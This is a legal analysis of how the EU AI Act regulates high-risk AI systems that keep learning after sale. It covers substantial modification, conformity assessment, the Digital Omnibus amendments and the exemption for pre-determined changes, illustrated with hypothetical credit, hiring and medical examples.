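# EU AI Act rules on high-risk AI systems that continue learning after market placement

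## How the AI Act regulates high-risk systems, and what it means for one to keep learning

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans certain AI practices and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or looks for tumours on medical scans. A company may sell a high-risk system in the EU only after someone has checked that it meets these requirements. The approach comes from product safety law, under which a manufacturer documents a design, shows that it meets the rules, attaches a CE mark and then sells copies.

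Some AI systems keep learning from the data they meet in use, so a check made before sale may no longer describe them accurately. Three provisions of the Act address this. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If the system continues to learn, changes that the provider (roughly, the company that develops and sells it) determined in advance do not count as one. The provider of a system that continues to learn must also limit the risk that the system's biased outputs distort its later inputs. Whether these rules can work is uncertain, especially for AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps with software tools and little human involvement. There is no evidence from enforcement yet, because the high-risk rules begin to apply only on 2 December 2027.

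### Which systems are high-risk, and who answers for them

According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts by establishing whether the software is an AI system and what its intended purpose is. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. The same general text classifier can therefore be classified differently depending on whether its provider sells it for sorting complaints or for screening job applicants.

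One way for an AI system to be classed as high-risk is to meet both conditions in Article 6(1), which RGPD's *Article 6* reprints. First, the system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, that product must require a third-party conformity assessment before sale. Section A of Annex I covers products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. For the vehicles and aircraft in Section B, the high-risk requirements take effect only through the separate laws for those sectors.

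A system can also be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of these areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, but the provider must document that judgement before sale. The practical scope of these categories is unsettled. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were a draft open for comment until 23 July 2026.

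The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, gives both definitions. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. If a software firm sells a tool for ranking applicants to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. This division suits a learning system less well than an ordinary one, because the firm must show that the tool meets the requirements while the tool keeps learning from the chain's applicants and hiring decisions.

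### From technical documentation to CE marking

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must first address the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which include risk management, data governance, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The provider then prepares technical documentation, with the contents prescribed by Annex IV, to record how the system meets these requirements. For a learning system, the documentation must also describe any future changes that the provider wants to exempt from reassessment (Annex IV, point 2(f)). The conformity assessment then has to demonstrate that the system meets the requirements. If it does, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking to show buyers and authorities that the system conforms.

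There are two ways of carrying out the assessment, and they differ a good deal in how much an outsider sees.

Under internal control, the provider assesses itself. The full procedure, reprinted in RGPD's *Annex VI*, has three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that the design process and the post-market monitoring (the continuing collection of data on how the system performs in use) are consistent with that documentation.

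The alternative brings in a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. The European Commission's *Annex VII* lets the notified body examine the documentation and, where relevant, the training, validation and testing data. The body can demand more tests or run its own, and if every other means of verification has failed, it can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters. A successful provider receives a certificate and then undergoes periodic audits. Point 4.7 matters most for systems that change. It requires the provider to tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, whether the provider plans the change or only becomes aware of it. The notified body then decides whether the change calls for a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

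Article 43 determines who takes which route. The European Commission's *Article 43* page still shows the text from before the July 2026 amendments, which replaced only the article's paragraph on products. The rules below include that replacement and the new application dates.

| System | Who assesses it | Procedure | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1), provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full | Provider or notified body, as the provider chooses | Annex VI or Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
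| Biometric systems, standards missing, restricted or only partly applied | Notified body | Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
| All other Annex III uses (points 2 to 8) | Provider | Annex VI | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | The product law's own procedure, with the high-risk requirements added | 2 August 2028 |

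For hiring, credit, education, policing and most other Annex III uses, no outsider has to read the technical documentation before the system is sold. The same company writes the list of permitted future changes and decides whether it is good enough. Authorities can inspect the documentation later. The Commission can also move these uses to the notified-body route under Article 43(6), taking into account how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

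The rules for Section A products have a different gap. Article 43(3) applies several points of Annex VII to the product procedures, but neither the old text nor the new one includes point 4.7. A learning medical device still needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but the duty to report smaller changes to a notified body has to come from medical-device law.

### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

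Most high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates to those in the table. According to its preamble, this was because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

Read literally, the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 43 is in Section 5 and Article 72, on post-market monitoring, is in Chapter IX, so both have applied since 2 August 2026. This has little practical effect, because no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

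The amendments leave almost all of the law on learning systems unchanged. They do not alter the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23), the rule on biased feedback in Article 15(4), or Article 43(4), which contains both the duty to reassess and the exemption from it. Annex IV is also unchanged, although small and mid-sized companies may now supply its contents on a simplified form that the Commission must produce and notified bodies must accept. This could matter for a learning system, depending on how much space the form leaves for describing planned changes. Only paragraph 3 of Article 72 is new. The Commission had been due to impose a binding template for the monitoring plan, but must now issue guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

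Three less direct amendments also bear on systems that learn.

- A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, among others, to high-risk products where the product law already gives equal or better protection. The feedback rule in Article 15(4) falls within that range, so a later act could switch it off for some products.
- Machinery moves from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation by separate acts that apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions it has to reflect include Article 15 but not Article 43, so the exemption for pre-determined changes will not automatically follow a learning industrial robot into its new regime.
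- Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply stay outside them unless their design changes significantly. One lawfully sold unit is enough to protect later units of the same type and model. (Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

It is unclear when a significant change in design would bring an older system that keeps learning under the Act. The amending regulation does not define such a change, and its preamble does not discuss learning in this context. Suppose a bank's supplier releases a credit model in November 2027 whose weights change every day, while the code that updates them stays the same. If "design" means the code and the learning method, the model could keep changing indefinitely without coming under the Act, but if it means the resulting model, it would come under the Act almost at once. The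 supplier could not then use the exemption for pre-determined changes, because these must be determined at the initial conformity assessment, which the model never had.

### Adaptiveness and "continue to learn"

Article 3(1) of the AI Act includes learning in use in its definition of an AI system, which "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe adaptiveness as a self-learning capability that allows the system's behaviour to change during use, so that it may give different results for the same inputs. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so software that never changes after release can still be an AI system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the definition authoritatively. They do, however, provide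 a usable test, which is whether the same input produces a different output in June than it did in January.

The guidelines also distinguish a system's objectives from its intended purpose. Objectives are internal, such as answering questions about a set of documents with few errors, while the intended purpose is external, such as helping one department of a company with certain tasks. A system can therefore greatly change how it pursues its objective without changing the intended purpose its provider set.

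Article 43(4) grants its exemption to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they reach the market, and Article 15(4) imposes its feedback duty on the same systems. A provider who claims the exemption therefore also accepts the duty, and neither applies to other systems. The Act does not define "learn". The closest it comes is Recital 128 in the preamble, which describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it.

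"Learn" can be read in two ways, and no court has had to choose between them. Under the behavioural reading, a system learns if the way it does its job changes by itself as a result of use. Recital 128 and the explanation of adaptiveness support this reading. Under the parameter reading, a system learns only if its internal numerical settings change. Article 3(29) supports this reading by defining training data as data used for fitting a system's "learnable parameters". But that definition covers only training data and does not restrict what "learn" means elsewhere, so the behavioural reading seems better.

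The Digital Omnibus gives limited guidance on what it means for a system to keep learning. Its new Annex XIV lists codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body is competent to assess, with one code for "AI systems that learn from their environment" and another that includes "Agentic AI". But the codes only define the competence of notified bodies, and the first could also describe a robot arm that learned by trial and error in the laboratory and has not changed since.

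### Four technical cases

A system's output is $y = f(x; w, m)$, where $x$ is the input, $w$ is the weights (the numerical parameters set by training) and $m$ is anything the system has stored from earlier use. The examples are hypothetical.

**Online weight updates.** A credit-scoring system predicts whether a borrower will repay. When the loan falls due, the system compares its prediction with the outcome and adjusts its weights, typically by the rule $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $L$ measures the error on the latest case and $\eta$ is a small step size. No one intervenes between updates, and the same application may receive a different score a month later. Such a system clearly fits the phrase on either reading.

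**A frozen model in a changing world.** An applicant-ranking tool trained on CVs from 2024 is still in use in 2029, by which time job titles and the names of software skills have changed. Here $w$ and $m$ are constant, but the mix of inputs $x$, or the relation between an input and the right answer, has changed. The tool may get much worse at its job, and the harm to people it wrongly rejects is no smaller because the cause lies outside the tool. But identical CVs still get identical scores, and nothing in the system has adapted, so it plainly does not "continue to learn". The Act deals with this problem through post-market monitoring and the general requirement of accuracy.

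**Periodic retraining.** The provider of a tumour-detection program collects new scans from hospitals, retrains the model every three months and installs the new weights. Whether this system "continues to learn" depends on who does the work. If the whole cycle is automated, including the tests a new version must pass before it goes live, the system continues to learn, as in online learning but at longer intervals. If engineers choose the scans, study the results and approve each release, it looks more like an ordinary software update, because people adapted the system and the recital refers to adapting "automatically". A provider could answer that this word appears only in the recital, not in Article 43(4). Oddly, the stricter view gives providers who keep people in control of each update a weaker claim to the exemption. They may still have an argument based on the definition of substantial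 modification, which excludes changes foreseen or planned in the initial assessment.

**Stored memory with fixed weights.** An assistant built on a large language model helps a benefits office assess claims. Its weights $w$ never change, but when a caseworker corrects it, it adds a note to its memory $m$, and it reads its notes before handling the next claim. The same claim can therefore get a different recommendation in June than in January. The assistant passes the guidelines' test for adaptiveness, and it is hard to describe this as anything other than automatically adapting how it carries out its function.

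There is also a respectable argument that the assistant does not continue to learn. Article 3(33) defines input data as data that a system receives or directly acquires and on the basis of which it produces an output, and a saved note fits that definition. On this view, the assistant is the same system in June as in January and only has more input, much as a search engine does not "learn" when someone adds a document to its index. The disagreement is about where the system ends. If the provider supplies the memory and the mechanism that writes to it, both seem to be parts of the AI system that the provider had to assess, and the Act regulates that whole system, not only the model. That favours treating the assistant as one that continues to learn. Still, the drafters' examples and definitions fit learning through weights much more easily than learning through this kind of memory, which many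 AI agents use to adapt.

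## When a change counts as a substantial modification

A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, so the meaning of that term decides how far a system may move away from the version that someone checked. The definition is in Article 3(23), and a change has to satisfy all four parts of it:

- It is a change to an AI system.
- It happens after the system reached the market or went into service.
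- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

Only the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 count here. An update that affects only the provider's quality management system under Article 17 is not a substantial modification. The word "affects" will probably cause the most disputes, but the other parts of the definition also exclude more changes than one might expect.

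### A change to the system, after sale, that the provider did not foresee

A substantial modification has to change the system itself, so a frozen model that gets worse only because the world has changed has not been substantially modified.

The same problem arises when one system depends on another. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital where a risk estimator scores patients before surgery and a ward monitor uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds. The estimator's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, following a plan declared in advance. A given score now means something slightly different, so the monitor's alarms may become unreliable. Even then, on a literal reading of the Act, neither system needs a new assessment, because the recalibration was planned and the monitor itself has not changed.

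(Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, or CERRE, a think tank. The series it belongs to received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE attributes the views to the author alone.)

The timing of a modification is usually obvious, but not when a provider tests a new version on some of its existing customers. Article 2(8) exempts testing before market placement from the Act, except for testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr points out that such a trial could count either as development work on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. If the trial version ranks real applicants, deployment seems the better description, because its mistakes affect those people. Article 60 already allows real-world tests of high-risk systems, subject to a testing plan, registration, official oversight and informed consent.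 There seems to be little reason to exempt a provider from these conditions just because it runs the test inside a product it already sells.

The clause on foresight uses both "foreseen" and "planned". A provider intends the changes it plans, but it can foresee a change without wanting it. Suppose the provider of a credit-scoring system writes in its risk file that scores will probably become less accurate for young borrowers. On a purely literal reading, that decline can then never be a substantial modification, so a provider that predicts more faults faces fewer reassessments.

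A better reading starts from Article 3(20), which defines a conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils the high-risk requirements. A provider foresees a change "in" that process only if it examined whether the system would still comply afterwards. The text does not compel this reading. (The exemption for pre-determined changes in Article 43(4) is separate from this clause.)

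Providers also choose how broad the initial assessment is. Schnurr notes that this choice determines in advance who will carry the burden of reassessment. Customers are free to vary the settings and uses that the provider has assessed, so a narrower assessment makes it more likely that a customer's change will need a new one.

A system's intended purpose can change without any change to its code. Under Recital 128, as the European Commission reproduces it, a changed purpose is enough to make the system a new one. Article 3(23) is poorly drafted on this point. One could read "not foreseen or planned" as limiting only changes that affect compliance, so that a change of purpose would count as a substantial modification even if the provider had foreseen it. This would rarely matter, because a purpose that the provider has assessed is not a modified one. It would matter for a use that the provider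 mentioned as a future possibility but never tested.

### What "affected" means

Suppose a provider declares that its applicant-ranking tool agrees with experienced recruiters in at least 85% of cases, and measures 90% agreement before sale. A later, unplanned update lowers agreement to 87%. The tool now performs worse than it did when the provider assessed it, but it still meets the declared level. Has the update affected the tool's compliance?

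On one reading, a change is not a substantial modification if the system complied before it and still complies afterwards. This gives companies a clear limit and lets them make improvements without a new assessment. But providers would then have to reassess a system only after it had broken the law, when they would have to repair or withdraw it anyway. The reading is also circular, because a provider would have to establish that the system no longer complied before knowing whether it needed a new assessment, and the purpose of the assessment is to establish compliance.

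The opposite answer is that any difference in how well a system meets the requirements affects compliance. The word "affect" covers improvements as well as declines, and Recital 128 supports this broad reading. It calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance and gives as an example a new operating system, which is seldom intended to make a product worse. But Article 3(23) requires that compliance "is affected", and a recital cannot widen an article. The broad reading would also require a new assessment for a rise from 90% to 93% and for many bug fixes, so a provider might prefer to leave a known fault unfixed.

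Product law suggests an answer in between. Recital 128 bases the concept on the "commonly established notion" of substantial modification in EU product rules, which the Commission set out in its 2022 Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook. Under the Blue Guide, as Schnurr summarises it, a modified product is a new product if three conditions hold together:

1. Its original performance, purpose or type has changed, and the initial risk assessment did not cover this.
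2. The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
3. Someone makes the product available or, where the relevant law requires it, puts it into service.

The Blue Guide has a parallel three-part test for software. It also allows companies to treat software updates and repairs as maintenance if these do not affect compliance with the applicable requirements. The AI Act uses the same verb, "affect". In the Blue Guide, however, the verb can hardly cover an update that only makes the product safer, because the test for a substantial modification requires a different hazard or a higher risk.

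The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements, has the definition of "substantial modification" closest to the AI Act's.

| Text | Changes foreseen by the provider | Effect required |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(23) | Excluded if foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment | Compliance "is affected", or the intended purpose changes |
| AI Act, Recital 128 | Excluded only for systems that continue to learn | The change "may affect" compliance, or the intended purpose changes |
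| Blue Guide (2022) | Excluded if foreseen in the initial risk assessment | A different hazard or a higher risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 3(30) | No exclusion in the definition | Compliance affected, or the intended purpose changes |

Under the AI Act, a new purpose is enough to make a change a substantial modification, whereas the Blue Guide also requires a different hazard or a higher risk. Unlike the Blue Guide, the AI Act does not require that someone make the modified product available. That omission suits systems that learn, because they can change at the customer's premises without anyone delivering them again.

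In its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission applied the Act's definition of substantial modification to software updates. According to Schnurr, the test was whether an update introduces new or increased risks that were not anticipated in the original risk assessment. The factors included new ways for an attacker to get in, new attack scenarios, and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks. The Commission therefore added an element of foresight that the definition lacks and interpreted "affects compliance" in terms of risk.

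The Commission published the final Cyber Resilience Act guidance on 27 July 2026. According to its announcement, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the guidance is non-binding, covers substantial modification and contains 67 practical examples. The announcement does not mention any change to the draft's test, so it is unclear whether the final version kept it. Even if it did, the test would give the AI Act a method but not a threshold, because a list of attack scenarios does not help decide whether a hiring tool has become unfair.

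Together, these sources favour reading "affected" in terms of risk, so that a change affects compliance if it creates a new risk or raises an existing one beyond what the provider assessed. Whether a change to the ranking tool counts then depends on the figure the provider used in its risk assessment. If the provider judged the risks acceptable at 85%, a fall to 87% stays within what it assessed. If it relied on the measured 90%, the fall probably counts. A uniform rise to 93% would not count in either case.

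However, updates seldom improve accuracy equally for everyone. Suppose that a tenth of applicants are over 50, and that an update raises overall accuracy from 90% to 93% but lowers it from 88% to 80% for this group. (Accuracy for everyone else rises from about 90.2% to 94.4%.) Older applicants then face a higher risk despite the better average, and bias against them is one of the things the data governance requirement is meant to prevent. The provider therefore cannot call an update an improvement until it has tested the results for different groups.

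### A new assessment, and possibly a new provider

A substantially modified system legally counts as a new AI system, and its new assessment becomes the baseline for judging later changes.

Schnurr reports that under the Blue Guide, companies do not have to repeat tests or write new documentation for aspects that a modification leaves unchanged. For example, if a vendor adds video analysis to a tool that reads CVs, it needs new evidence on data, accuracy and bias for the video component and for the combined score. It could probably keep its tests of an unchanged logging function.

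This saving is smaller when the model itself has changed. Engineers can often show that a change in one part of a conventional program cannot affect another part, but retraining a neural network may alter its output for any input. The provider therefore usually has to rerun the old accuracy and bias tests to check whether the results still hold. The evidence it can safely reuse is mostly about the software around the model.

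Under Article 25(1)(b), reprinted in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's obligations, if the system remains high-risk. A supermarket chain that substantially modified a hiring tool it had bought would have to produce technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment, and it may lack the staff and knowledge to do either.

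It is unclear how often substantial modification will happen. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a law firm's explainer, it is generally not an option with off-the-shelf tools that have a specific function. That seems right for software that customers can't adjust, but less convincing for a product that lets them retrain the model or connect new data.

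Under Article 25(2), the original provider must help the new provider with information, technical access and other assistance. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk system. This exception makes sense for a general chatbot, but its wording does not fit a hiring tool that was high-risk from the start, so the tool's vendor probably cannot rely on it.

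A deployer may be unable to tell whether a change is substantial, because that depends on what the provider foresaw in an assessment the deployer may never have seen. Deployers normally receive instructions for use and not the full technical documentation, so a deployer could become a provider without knowing it. Schnurr also finds no direct duty on a third party to tell the original provider about a modification, so the company best placed to recognise the problem may never hear of it.

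When a system learns in use, it is unclear who makes a modification. The customer supplies the data, but the provider built and sold the mechanism that turns data into changed behaviour. If the customer uses the system as instructed, responsibility should stay with the provider, because Article 25(1)(b) transfers it to a third party only if that party makes the modification, and ordinary use hardly amounts to that. The argument is weaker if the customer feeds the system a kind of data that the instructions exclude.

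### Systems sold before the rules apply

Article 111(2) raises a similar question because it brings older systems under the Act only after a significant change in design. *Article 111* reprints the 2024 wording, which set the cut-off date at 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved that date to match the postponed rules. A change made before the cut-off does not count, however large.

Recital 177 of the original Act gives some guidance on what "significant" means. It treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, and it mentions changes of intended purpose as well as design. For the credit model released in November 2027 whose weights change daily, the difference between code and weights therefore matters less than whether the learning affects compliance or changes the model's purpose.

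Under Article 3(23), whether a change is substantial depends partly on whether the provider foresaw it in the initial conformity assessment, but a system placed on the market before the cut-off may never have had one under the Act. A strict authority could conclude that the provider therefore foresaw nothing in the legal sense, so any learning that affects compliance would bring the system under the Act. The provider could reply that its design documents from before the cut-off should replace the missing assessment, and that learning as designed is not a change of design.

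The supplier's argument fits the wording of Article 111(2) better. It also fits the purpose of a transitional rule, which is to let people keep using what they lawfully bought. The article does not deny this protection to systems that learn. But the argument would also let the model change without limit, so a court might accept the kind of learning the supplier designed but treat a new purpose or a new kind of risk as a significant change.

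Either rule would be hard to enforce. An authority investigating the model in 2030 would have to show how it differed from the version in use on 2 December 2027, but the Act did not require the supplier of an older system to record the system's performance on that day.

### Four changes to a recruitment system

Schnurr gives a recruitment system as an example of a close case. A retailer buys a tool that the vendor has assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to consider existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a function that analyses video recordings. Together, these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if nobody anticipated them in the initial assessment, because they expand the tool's purpose from recruitment to promotion and introduce new data and functions.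 The retailer would then become the provider.

The four variants below each change less.

**Wider job roles.** The retailer uses the unchanged tool for every job it advertises, including accountants and store managers. This is arguably a substantial modification because the assessed purpose named entry-level retail roles, and Article 3(12) includes the "specific context and conditions of use" in the intended purpose. A test on applications for cashier jobs is also weak evidence of how well the tool ranks accountants. However, the tool is still used for recruitment, which is the same use in Annex III, and Schnurr regards expansion within a single listed use as ambiguous.

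Whether the tool's purpose has changed probably depends on who extends it to all jobs. The intended purpose is what the provider, here the vendor, specifies, so a retailer that ignores the instructions is misusing the tool and has not obviously changed its purpose. If the vendor rewrites its instructions and sales material to cover all jobs, it has changed the purpose even though the code is the same. The vendor could have avoided the question by covering all jobs from the start. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), a commentary on the Commission's draft classification guidelines, the provider of a multi-purpose system must describe its different uses so that it can classify each one. This takes more work before sale but reduces surprises later.

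**Retraining on fresh data.** The HR department periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. The new data are of the same kind, but performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. The retraining looks like maintenance, and a vendor that provides a retraining function has surely foreseen its use, but not necessarily the result. If the new model ranks women less accurately than the assessed one did, nobody has shown that it still meets the requirements.

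A sensible test is whether the vendor set limits for each group and required every new version to meet them. Retraining within those limits would not be a substantial modification, but putting a version that fell outside them into use would be. Without any limits, the vendor can hardly claim that it assessed the change, and the retailer could become the provider because it carried out the retraining.

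**Changed scoring weights.** The HR department uses an interface supplied by the vendor to change how much weight the tool gives to criteria such as experience or qualifications, and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. These weights are not the numerical parameters inside the model. The code and training data stay the same. Since the vendor built the controls, it seems to have foreseen their use.

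The risks can still change considerably. A heavy weight on uninterrupted employment would rank parents who took time off lower, whereas a lower cut-off might help them by sending more applications to a human recruiter. The vendor cannot have tested every setting, since five criteria with ten possible levels each already give 100,000 combinations. But the vendor could test the extremes and block settings that produce unfair results, and changes within the tested range would then not be substantial. If the interface allows settings that the vendor never considered, the main fault lies in the original assessment. Making the retailer responsible as a new provider would be harsh when it only used the controls it was given.

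**A swapped underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose AI model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's predictive accuracy. This is the clearest candidate of the four, because a different component now produces the rankings and most of the evidence on accuracy and bias is about the old one. Better average performance would not show that the new model is safe for every group. Announcing regular upgrades in the initial assessment is not enough either, because the vendor could not have tested a model that did not yet exist. The vendor would have a stronger case if it had specified in advance which tests any replacement must pass.

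The exemption for systems that continue to learn is unlikely to apply, because the vendor replaced the model and the system did not adapt automatically. There is also no numerical threshold for deciding whether this kind of change is substantial. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses the threshold the Commission uses for general-purpose models. A company that modifies such a model may count as the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. But a vendor that swaps one finished model for another may change every ranking without doing any training.

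If the vendor uses the model through an online service, the model's developer could replace the model without the vendor deciding on the swap or changing its own code. The hiring tool would still have changed, and the vendor would remain its provider. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply, and advance notice of new versions would be an obvious term to include.

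### The guidance that providers are waiting for

Schnurr proposes that the Commission ask whether a change adds functions that create new or greater risks, significantly affects how well the system does its job, or significantly affects properties such as bias, robustness or interpretability. He would also add numerical thresholds where feasible and lists of changes that do and do not qualify, like those in existing guidance on medical-device software. These questions would help with the retrained and swapped models, although the word "significantly" leaves much of the original uncertainty.

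He also sorts changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, safeguards such as output filters, or the organisation. Organisational changes fit the law less well. If a retailer halves the number of staff who review the tool's rankings, human oversight may become inadequate, but it is doubtful that this is a change "to an AI system".

Companies that update their products often, including CERRE's corporate members, would benefit from a narrow definition, and the paper recommends that routine changes generally stay outside it. The argument that a broad definition would discourage improvements is still a good one. The paper also suggests periodically checking whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, which is less convenient for these companies.

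Article 96(1)(c) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 96* page gives no deadline for them, although the guidelines that the Digital Omnibus added on overlaps with product law are due by 1 August 2027. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced that the Commission would develop guidance on a broad range of practical issues that year. In June, Schnurr described the guidelines on substantial modification as still in preparation. As of late October 2026, the Commission appears to have published neither a draft nor a final version.

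Technical standards do not yet clarify when a change is substantial. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI was available by then. It covers quality management, which is not among the requirements that determine whether a modification is substantial.

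## The exemption for changes the provider determined in advance

Under the second sentence of Article 43(4), changes that the provider determined in advance are not substantial modifications. Without this exemption, anything a system learned could count as one, and some systems would need a new conformity assessment every day. Point 2(f) of Annex IV specifies how the technical documentation must describe these changes, and Recital 128 adds that the provider must have assessed them as well.

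### The conditions

Read together, the three texts set five conditions:

1. The system continues to learn after it reaches the market or goes into service.
2. The provider has determined both the change to the system and the effect on its performance.
3. The provider did so by the time of the initial conformity assessment, and assessed the changes as part of it.
4. The technical documentation describes the changes in detail.
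5. The documentation also explains the technical solutions that "ensure continuous compliance" with the high-risk requirements.

Because of the timing condition, a provider can't enlarge the exemption later. Article 11 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation up to date, but adding a description of a new kind of change doesn't mean the change was determined at the start. The provider would still have to put the system through a new assessment or argue that the change is not substantial for some other reason.

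The exemption also does not seem to cover a new intended purpose. Article 3(18), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a change in performance is a change in how well the system achieves the same purpose. If the vendor of a hiring tool writes in its plan that the tool will start ranking employees for promotion in 2029, that is a new purpose, and the plan does not exempt the vendor from assessing the tool for it.

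Meeting the conditions exempts the provider only from a new assessment. The system must still satisfy Articles 8 to 15 after every update, even one that follows the provider's plan exactly. If it does not, the provider must correct or withdraw it.

Article 13(3)(c) also requires the instructions for use, which deployers receive, to list the pre-determined changes to the system and its performance. This helps a company that has bought a learning system judge whether a shift in the system's behaviour is normal. The instructions need not include the supporting test results.

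### How the text changed between 2021 and 2024

The exemption is older than the rule that excludes changes the provider foresaw or planned from the definition of substantial modification, with which it now overlaps. The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the original proposal, already contained the exemption in almost exactly its present words. But it defined substantial modification as any change after sale that affected compliance or modified the intended purpose, even if the provider had planned it. The exemption was then the only way to plan a change that affected compliance and avoid reassessment. It applied only to systems that continued learning, so a vendor of conventional software gained nothing by announcing an update in advance.

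The European Parliament proposed a general exclusion in June 2023, and the adopted Act included part of what it proposed. EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, shows Parliament's amendments beside the Commission's text.

| Point | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes excluded by the definition | None | Those foreseen or planned in the initial risk assessment | Those foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment |
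| Several changes taken together | Not mentioned | "A series of modifications" can count | Not mentioned |
| Changes that require reassessment, according to the recital | Those that may affect compliance | Unplanned ones that may create a new unacceptable risk and significantly affect compliance | Those that may affect compliance |
| Changes exempted by the recital | Pre-determined and assessed changes to learning systems | The same, plus security updates | Pre-determined and assessed changes to learning systems |

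(A changed purpose requires reassessment in all three versions of the recital.)

The change from "risk assessment" to "conformity assessment" supports the stricter view of foresight, which requires the provider to have examined whether the system would still comply. In a risk assessment, the provider can simply record that accuracy may fall for some group.

Parliament's reference to a series of modifications would have helped with systems that change a little every month. The adopted Act omits it. The legislators may have rejected the idea, or they may have thought it unnecessary because an authority can always compare the current system with the one that was assessed. The clause on security updates, also dropped, matters less because it was circular, exempting those updates only if they did not amount to a substantial modification.

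The 2021 definition of training data gave the weights of a neural network as an example of learnable parameters. Parliament proposed deleting the example, and the adopted definition does not contain it. Its removal is weak evidence against the argument that only a system with changing weights continues to learn, because it was only an example in the definition of a different term.

### What the exemption adds to the definition

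Article 3(23) now excludes foreseen and planned changes for every high-risk system, so a documented change to a learning system appears to be exempt from reassessment under both that article and the specific exemption for learning systems. The overlap has at least three possible explanations.

The simplest interpretation is that the exemption only clarifies the definition. This fits the history well, since the exemption was there first, the legislators later added a broader exclusion elsewhere, and nobody removed the original. However, courts usually prefer an interpretation that gives each provision some effect, and the exemption contains conditions that the definition lacks. If the exemption were only a clarification, a provider could ignore Annex IV, point 2(f) and rely on having foreseen the change.

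Article 43(4) could instead be a stricter rule that replaces the general exclusion for learning systems. A provider of ordinary software would then only need to have foreseen a change in its assessment, while the provider of a learning system would also need a detailed description and technical solutions. The difference would make sense because engineers normally look at a new version of ordinary software before releasing it, whereas a learning system may change without anyone looking. Recital 128 also supports this reading, because it exempts changes "provided that" the provider has pre-determined and assessed them. However, Article 43(4) states only that documented changes are not substantial modifications, which does not imply that undocumented changes are.

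The exemption can also be read as a safe harbour. If a provider meets the conditions, the change is not substantial, and the provider does not have to argue about whether it "affects" compliance. Any other change to the learning system is assessed under the general definition of substantial modification. This reading fits the categorical wording of Article 43(4) best and is close to the view of Schnurr, who treats the provision as a qualification of the rule on changes that affect compliance.

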